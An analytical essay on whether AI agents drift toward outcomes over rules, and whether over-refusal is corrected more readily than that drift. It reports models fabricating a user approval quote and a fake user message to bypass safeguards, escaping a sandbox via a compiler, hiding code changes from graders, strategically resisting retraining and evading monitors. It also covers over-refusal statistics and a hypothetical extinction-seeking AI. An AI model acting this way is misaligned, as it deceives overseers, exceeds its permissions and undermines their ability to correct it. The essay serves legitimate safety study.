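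Carlsmith also mentions the successor problem. An AI that is averse to lying in pursuit of a goal might build another AI that lies to achieve the same goal. But building such an AI is itself an action, so a good enough disposition to reject dangerous actions should apply to it. This is a version of Byrnes's point about responsibility. The disposition helps only if the AI recognizes that what it is building is dangerous, and it may not recognize this if the successor's norms are only a little weaker than its own.

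Carlsmith doubts that capable agents face strong pressure to abandon norms to avoid being exploited. Some people expect this pressure because norm-following makes agents inconsistent, which others can exploit. But theorems about consistent preferences don't rule out preferences that change over time, and charm and energy seem to matter much more to success than perfect consistency does. Carlsmith worries more about a more ordinary pressure. An agent that refuses to break the law will find it harder to make money, and this pressure grows with the desire for money and the opportunities for crime.

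Carlsmith's plan relies on norms mainly in AIs of intermediate ability that have few opportunities to seize power. These AIs could then help people find a safer way to build stronger ones. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on poorly understood motives in AIs smarter than people. So the plan could succeed even if reflection eventually weakens the norms, as long as this happens slowly enough.

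### What existing rigid agents can tell us

The rigid agents discussed so far provide very little evidence about this. A model that refuses to explain how to turn off the lights has not examined its rule and decided to keep it, and it doesn't choose what the next model will value. A filter can't reflect, and an overtrained rat can't choose what other rats want. Their rigidity doesn't weaken Gillen's argument, which concerns what agents do when they redesign themselves or build others.

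People are a closer comparison, since they reflect on their norms and teach them to children and recruits. They also resent violations by strangers, so human norms often include the extra concern that Gillen thinks a bare rule lacks. This shows that norms can carry over, but not that an AI's norms will include that concern. In the retelling experiment about purple berries, the rule outlasted its reason, which suggests that a rule can survive without an understood purpose. But the participants were passing on a text and had no goal that the rule obstructed.

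Work by Kutasov and colleagues provides one modest example from AI. Claude rewrote training answers to fit its constitution more closely, and a model trained on the rewritten answers behaved much better. This resembles Greenblatt's case of a developer who asks an AI to pass on its norms. The example doesn't test Gillen's claim, because the developers chose the norms and Claude had no competing goal.

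In a better test, researchers would take a model that reliably follows some rule while pursuing a goal, and ask it to write instructions for a helper that will pursue the same goal alone. They would not mention the rule, and would design the task so that a helper without it could achieve more. If the model regularly passed on the goal but left out the rule, even after a reminder that the helper would face cases where the two conflict, that would be the first direct support for Gillen's argument. If it passed on both, researchers could tell it that the rule would do no good in the helper's situation. A model that still included the rule would be a much better counterexample to consequentialist dominance than any refusal.

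## Whether rigid rule-following corrects itself and outcome-focused drift does not

Even if training, incentives and reflection pushed agents toward rules as often as toward outcomes, outcome-focused desires could still gain ground if people noticed and fixed most needless rule-following but missed most drift toward outcomes. An error is self-correcting if it produces the feedback that reduces it, as when a pinching shoe makes its wearer loosen the laces. An odorless gas leak is not self-correcting, because it gives nobody a reason to look for it.

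### The asymmetry argument

Half of the argument is that users notice rigid rule-following more easily than outcome-focused drift. A user whose harmless question is refused knows at once that something has gone wrong, and may complain or switch to another product. But if an agent falsifies a record to meet a sales target, the user is pleased with the result and won't discover the problem until somebody checks the record.

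An agent that wants a certain future has a reason to keep wanting it, because its later self will then keep working toward it. If the agent expects its overseers to retrain it once they learn what it wants, it also has a reason to keep them from finding out, because retraining threatens that future. A rule about present conduct gives an agent neither reason, since the agent can submit to retraining without breaking the rule.

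In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that people feel no particular pressure to protect their values from change. The desires they endorse are mostly those that would impress their friends and idols, so if their friends admire open-mindedness, they will want to be open to change too. Byrnes expects a machine without Approval Reward to keep its goals and, after reflection, pursue them more effectively. If an agent's norms depended on approval and its goals did not, overseers could revise the norms more easily than the goals. But so could anyone else whose approval the agent valued, including a manipulative user who wanted to remove a good rule.

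### What correction requires

An error corrects itself only under three conditions:

1. The error produces a signal that something is wrong.
2. The signal reaches someone able to change the agent.
3. The agent does not weaken the signal.

Suppose that people notice a share *v* of an agent's errors, that a share *r* of those reports would reach someone who can act, and that the agent suppresses a share *w* of them. If every report that gets through leads to a fix, one round of correction removes a fraction *vr*(1 − *w*) of the errors. After *n* rounds, the share left is

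(1 − *vr*(1 − *w*))^*n*.

Some invented figures show how much the setting matters:

| Case | Noticed (*v*) | Would reach someone who can act (*r*) | Suppressed (*w*) | Errors left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals by a chatbot | 90% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Drift toward outcomes in a capable agent | 10% | 90% | 50% | 79% |
| Needless strictness in a public monopoly | 90% | 5% | 50% | 89% |

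Because the shares are multiplied together, one very low share is enough to stop correction. In this example, the officials' strictness lasts longer than the agent's drift, even though nearly everyone who deals with the officials can see how strict they are.

### Which errors people notice

Refusals have been easy for developers to find, because users point them out. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* describes how the company used feedback from customers and users in 2024 to collect harmless requests that Claude 2.1 tended to refuse. In one example, Claude 2.1 refused on ethical grounds to help with a science fiction novel, while Claude 3 Opus outlined a structure for it. Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of XSTest's safe prompts, and Claude 3 Opus wrongly refused 9%.

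Opus, the largest of the three Claude 3 models, also wrongly refused prompts less often than the two smaller models. Anthropic thought Opus was better at recognizing that the prompts were not really harmful. This is some evidence that capability reduces needless refusals, although Anthropic does not say how similar the three models' training was.

Feedback came faster in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that passed certain requests to an older, weaker model and told the user. Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research had to hand over the question of what a prion is (a misfolded protein that can cause disease). Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on about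 8% of its tasks, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic soon said it was working to reduce false alarms in biology, and Fable 5.1, released in September, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

But people complain about a restriction only if they can tell it exists. Fable 5 had another set of safeguards, for work on developing advanced language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* explains that the launch announcement listed only the kinds of safeguard that notify users, while the system card described this further category. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the visible filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views, and the less visible restriction as the damaging part of the release. By June 11, two days after the card first appeared, Anthropic had revised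 it to note that the previous version described only the initial form of these safeguards. This quick correction began with a disclosure, without which users might have taken the safeguards' effects for ordinary mistakes.

Excessive caution can also harm people who never learn of it. A patient may die because an over-cautious committee delayed a treatment, and the family will not know there was anything to complain about. Similarly, outsiders rarely learned when the utility commissioners in Leaver's study had been wrong to do nothing.

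Drift toward outcomes is often harder to see because the task gets done. One of Anthropic's testing partners placed Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test without anyone noticing, even though neither model tried to hide it.

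Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity and doesn't consider it evidence of significant misalignment, but acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught both this case and the more serious cybersecurity incidents. When a result looks right, an evaluator has little reason to read the whole record of how the model reached it.

### What developers do with the signal

A developer that learns of an error can usually change the training, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly refused fewer requests than Claude 3 Opus and correctly refused more. By 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* covered problems with reward hacking as well as work to reduce refusals, so the company was looking for errors in both directions.

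The record since then is not one of steady decline, since over-refusal rose again on some tests with Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5. On Anthropic's general tests, needless refusals are now so rare that they can hardly fall further, but the newest model in the comparison handled harmful requests slightly worse:

| Model, without standing instructions | Released in 2026 | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
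|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 0.01% | 96.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | 0.59% | 96.67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.09% | 96.34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0% | 94.67% |

(These tests leave out the extra filters that caused most of the trouble with Fable 5, and they use different prompts from XSTest, so the figures don't continue the series from 2024.)

Most of the drop between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related details. In one case it withheld an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders are deliberately strict, and many of these answers discouraged drug use, so some of the "errors" may be good judgment. When Anthropic added the standing instructions it uses on its own website, safe handling rose to 99.53% and needless refusals rose to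 0.34%. Anthropic is balancing unsafe answers against needless refusals, and responding to complaints about one can push the model too far toward the other.

However, both kinds of error can decrease at the same time. According to an October summary by Anthropic (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of legitimate security requests, up from 88.7%. Making the model more or less cautious overall could not have improved both rates.

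Drift toward outcomes has responded to correction too. While Anthropic was training the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, some computer-use exercises accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details. Related cheating then appeared in exercises outside that training. This fits the training argument for dominance, because the model learned to get around a barrier when it was rewarded for results. Anthropic ended that reward by auditing every exercise of this kind and removing the faulty ones from later training runs.

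The finished model cheated successfully in training exercises at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model. In tests where the answer to a coding task had leaked into its working environment, it was significantly less likely than Opus 5 to use the answer without telling the user. Removing the faulty exercises can't explain these improvements, since that change applied only to later runs.

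Opus 5.5, which came out later the same month, provides a clearer case. Anthropic tested it in varied scenarios meant to tempt it to cross the boundaries of its sandbox, and it tried to in 1.5% of cases. In all of those, it got past a weak barrier only to read something, stopped at stronger ones, and clearly reported what it had done. Anthropic takes this as a sign that recent training changes meant to curb this behavior have had a strong effect. So drift toward outcomes isn't permanent in current models, at least when a developer knows what to look for.

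### Customers who cannot leave

Developers have a commercial reason to listen to complaints about refusals. Merton noticed how much an organization's reason to listen depends on competition. Clients whom a private firm treats badly can protest effectively by taking their business elsewhere, but clients of a public monopoly can't. Other officials may not help them either, because they side with their colleagues out of loyalty.

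Most people who use chatbots can switch to another one, but someone whose benefits claim goes through a government's only AI system might face the same needless refusals for years. The ability to leave doesn't guarantee flexibility, though, as Bozeman and Rainey's survey of private and public managers suggested.

In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) describes how procedures piled up in American government over decades. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wanted to make a rule only had to announce the subject, accept comments and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. In the 1960s and 1970s, courts expanded these duties. Agencies had to disclose the evidence they relied on, answer every vital comment, and start again if the final rule differed too much from the proposal. Since an agency can't predict which comments a court will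 consider vital, a cautious one answers nearly all of them at length. Congress and successive presidents then added disclosure laws, White House review, and studies of the effects on small businesses and local governments.

Each addition had a purpose, but together they can slow an agency's work or stop it altogether. Agencies can drop procedures that they adopted voluntarily. They can't drop those that Congress or the courts have imposed, even if they find them useless, so the people who see the problem most clearly lack the power to fix it. (*Do Rules Breed Rules? (2016)* studies a related source of growth at the gas company Gasunie, where the question is how rules from outside lead an organization to write more of its own.)

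Bagley found "zero public pressure" to remove the main procedural burdens on agencies. Rules for business have faced more pressure. President Obama ordered agencies to look for outdated regulations, and President Trump told them to withdraw two old rules for every new one. Businesses notice what a regulation costs them, and complain. But when a procedure prevents an agency from writing a safety rule, the people it would have protected may never find out. Courts don't make up for this, because they almost never meaningfully review an agency's failure to act.

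But a procedure can outlast its usefulness to the public without anyone valuing it for its own sake. Bagley collected 106 reported challenges to agency rulemaking in two federal courts in Washington from 2015 and 2016. Regulated businesses and their trade associations brought 66 of them, while public interest groups took part in 30. Firms that want to delay regulation have a practical reason to defend procedures that cause delay, and presidents may have practical reasons to keep procedures too. Many people expected President Clinton to end the White House review that President Reagan had used to restrain agencies, but Clinton kept it, with a 90-day limit, because it also helped a White House with other priorities. These procedures survived partly because they helped someone get an outcome they wanted.

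An essay from the Niskanen Center counts Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka among the liberals who have since embraced Bagley's complaint. Simon Whitney, a physician, has made a similar complaint about ethics review of medical research, where procedures meant to protect patients can delay studies that would help them. If such criticism leads to repeals, the correction will have taken decades and come mainly from outside the agencies.

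### Do rules stop multiplying?

Schulz (1998) offers some hope that the growth of rules limits itself. Using records of rule-making at a large American research university, Schulz found that the university produced new rules more slowly as the number of existing rules increased. This contradicts the idea that every rule leads to more rules.

Even with slower growth, however, the number of rules can keep rising. If the university adds ten rules a year when it has 100 and three a year when it has 400, the total goes up every year unless somebody repeals some. Growth slows because an organization with more rules handles more of its problems in a programmed way, so it has less experience of new situations and learns less from them. Business Psychology's *Latest Findings* reports that Schulz often found people stretching old rules to fit problems the rules were not written for. A model does much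 the same when it applies its rule against helping with violence to a question about killing the lights.

So the number of new rules can fall while rigidity increases. Schulz did not expect organizations to fix this without a deliberate effort, and recommended abandoning rules wholesale or giving each one an expiry date. With an expiry date, a useless rule disappears unless someone argues for renewing it, instead of staying until someone argues for repeal. But people would also have to defend useful rules regularly, and some of those might lapse by oversight.

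Large reductions in rules do happen. *Weber and legal rule evolution* followed the sections of a regional water law over 90 years. The law grew gradually, mostly through revisions of existing sections, but shrank suddenly more than once. Court rulings, political changes and shocks such as war drove the growth, yet the law ended up smaller and tighter than it began. Anyone who studied only a period of growth would have concluded that the rules would keep accumulating.

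### When the agent interferes with the signal

The asymmetry argument assumes that outcome-focused agents will hide their errors and rule-followers won't. Officials don't fit the second assumption well. Merton thought they resist changes to their routines partly to protect their position, but perhaps more out of pride in their craft, especially when other people impose the changes. He noted that even pickpockets take pride in mastering a difficult and prestigious theft despite the added risk.

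Merton also repeats a report that officials who feel slighted by a newly elected superior may withhold details so that the superior makes mistakes and takes the blame. If the superior tries to dominate them, they may send more documents than the superior can sign, let alone read. Both tactics keep information from the person best placed to reform the office. A rule-bound group can therefore interfere with correction as effectively as a schemer, whether its members are defending a routine they value or just their status.

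Among AI models, the clearest examples so far involve getting a task done. In one case found by Anthropic's monitoring, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation, "Bypass limit for deletes please", that the user had never written. In another, a second agent refused to post a code review because no user had approved it, so the model started a new agent with a message presented as coming from the user. An automatic safeguard blocked that attempt. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than one in 10,000 of the completions it monitored, and describes them as attempts to finish the user's task, with no independent goal behind them. They still show that a desire for results, without any plan to preserve its goals, is enough to make a model falsify the user approval that its overseers rely on.

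More capable models are better at avoiding notice when evaluators ask them to. Anthropic tests whether a model can secretly complete a harmful side task while doing an assigned job. An automated monitor that can read the model's reasoning almost always catches Opus 5.5. In a test where the monitor could not read the reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and the smaller Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6%, partly because Haiku often declined to try. These tests measure whether models can avoid notice when asked, not whether they are inclined to. The results suggest that *w*, the share of signals an agent could suppress if it wanted to, may rise with capability, and that overseers depend heavily on reading a model's reasoning.

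The low measured rate of reward hacking could reflect less cheating or better concealment. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 controls the content of its reasoning more reliably than most earlier models, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but successful deception of this kind would evade monitoring. This result is therefore less reassuring than a clean result about refusals, which models have little reason to hide.

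A model's honesty can partly restore the signal that overseers need to find a failure. During some training exercises, Claude models hid code changes from the automated grader so that their work would pass. Anthropic then gave models the records of these sessions and asked them to summarize the work, without asking directly about the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the changes 96.2% of the time. A norm of honesty toward people can therefore survive even after other norms have failed. If training rewarded a model for omitting such changes from its summaries, overseers would lose this signal and might not notice the loss.

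### When a rule gives an agent a reason to resist

Whether retraining can frustrate a rule-follower also depends on what the rule covers. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI following standard duty-based moral theories need not be especially safe, partly because it might act to prevent its own future violations.

Many such theories hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit. This looks like a cautious principle to give a machine, but D'Alessandro shows how it could lead to an alarming conclusion:

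1. Anyone who has a child causes somebody to exist who will experience both pains and pleasures.
2. On this principle, a harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
3. The pleasures of a typical life are not dramatically greater than its pains.
4. Having children is therefore wrong.

Mogensen and MacAskill present a related argument that counts against nearly all action. Everyday acts slightly change when children are conceived, and so change who will be born. Anyone who acts therefore helps cause every harm in those people's lives, whereas someone who does nothing only allows harm. On this argument, the safest course is to do as little as possible. An AI that accepted it would be an extreme case of over-refusal, caused by reasoning rather than a crude trigger.

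Users would notice at once if an AI's rigid rule-following led it to disregard many of their requests, and D'Alessandro expects that they would probably replace it. This seems to support the view that rigidity corrects itself. But the AI might foresee being replaced. If it regarded a retrained version as its future self, or felt responsible for its successor, it would have a reason to prevent the replacement.

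How it would act depends on the exact form of the rule. D'Alessandro's distinctions are easier to see with a rule against lying. Suppose an agent expects that retraining will make it lie often:

| What the agent wants | Reason to resist retraining? | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Not to lie now | No | Accept the retraining |
| To tell as few lies as possible over its lifetime | Yes | Lie to its overseers once to prevent many later lies |
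| The same, but without lying to achieve it | Yes | Argue against the retraining, or refuse to cooperate |
| For people in general to lie less, without lying itself | Yes | Also try to change how people behave |

The stakes are far higher in D'Alessandro's own example. An AI that wanted to minimize its lifetime wrongs, and believed that creating people was wrong, might disable some 10 billion humans to stop them from using it to help create 10²³ or more beings. An AI that refused to commit any wrong along the way might still try to persuade humanity to stop having children. If it were very persuasive, it might need to convince only a small group of leaders.

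Several steps are open to challenge. D'Alessandro thinks the philosopher Unruh correctly answers the paralysis argument by saying that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act doesn't raise anyone's prior risk of harm. People who hold these moral theories usually take a monstrous conclusion as a sign that they have made a mistake, and an AI might do the same, although D'Alessandro doubts that we can rely on it. The paper also assumes that developers could give an AI a moral theory of their choice. Current models follow a mixture of learned rules, cues and judgments, and nobody has shown one reasoning from a principle about harm to a case for human extinction.

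The less dramatic point about retraining has more support. In one experiment, a model trained to refuse harmful requests acted strategically to keep that disposition when it believed further training would remove it. Such a model may care about the harm its later self would do, or about its own record of conduct. Either way, it cares about the future, and an agent that tells one lie now to avoid telling many later is ranking actions by their results. The asymmetry argument is therefore right about an agent whose rules apply only to its present act, but a rule that makes an agent care about its future conduct gives it some of the same reasons to resist correction as any other goal would.

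### Who makes the correction

Developers, customers, courts and legislatures have made nearly all of these corrections. An agent can also correct itself, but only if the error conflicts with one of its own desires. For example, an official has to still care about applicants to see that a residence rule has stopped serving its purpose. Merton thought that people for whom the rules had acquired a meaning of their own seldom fully recognized the damage.

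An agent can find its own drift toward outcomes just as hard to notice. If it meets its target by falsifying records, it will see a success unless it still wants to be honest. It may also recognize the error and fail to correct it, as some models did after inheriting a drifted stock portfolio.

According to Byrnes, when people reflect, the desires they endorse lead them to plan against the urges they don't. Somebody who endorses honesty may treat the temptation to pad an expense claim as an urge, and ask a colleague to check the figures. Somebody who endorses only getting rich may likewise treat a lingering scruple as an urge, and try to get over it. Self-correction can therefore favor the norm or the outcome, depending on which one the agent endorses.

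Whether a correction supports consequentialist dominance also depends on who makes it. When an agent with both kinds of desire drops a rule because the rule no longer helps, its desire about the outcome has won a conflict, which supports the claim. When a developer trains a model out of needless refusals, the developer's desire for a useful product has won, and the model's own desires may have played no part. Such corrections still affect which models people use. If developers removed 95% of needless refusals and only 21% of outcome-focused drift, as in the invented figures above, the remaining models would lean toward outcomes even if training had produced both errors equally often and neither kind of desire had an advantage inside the agent.
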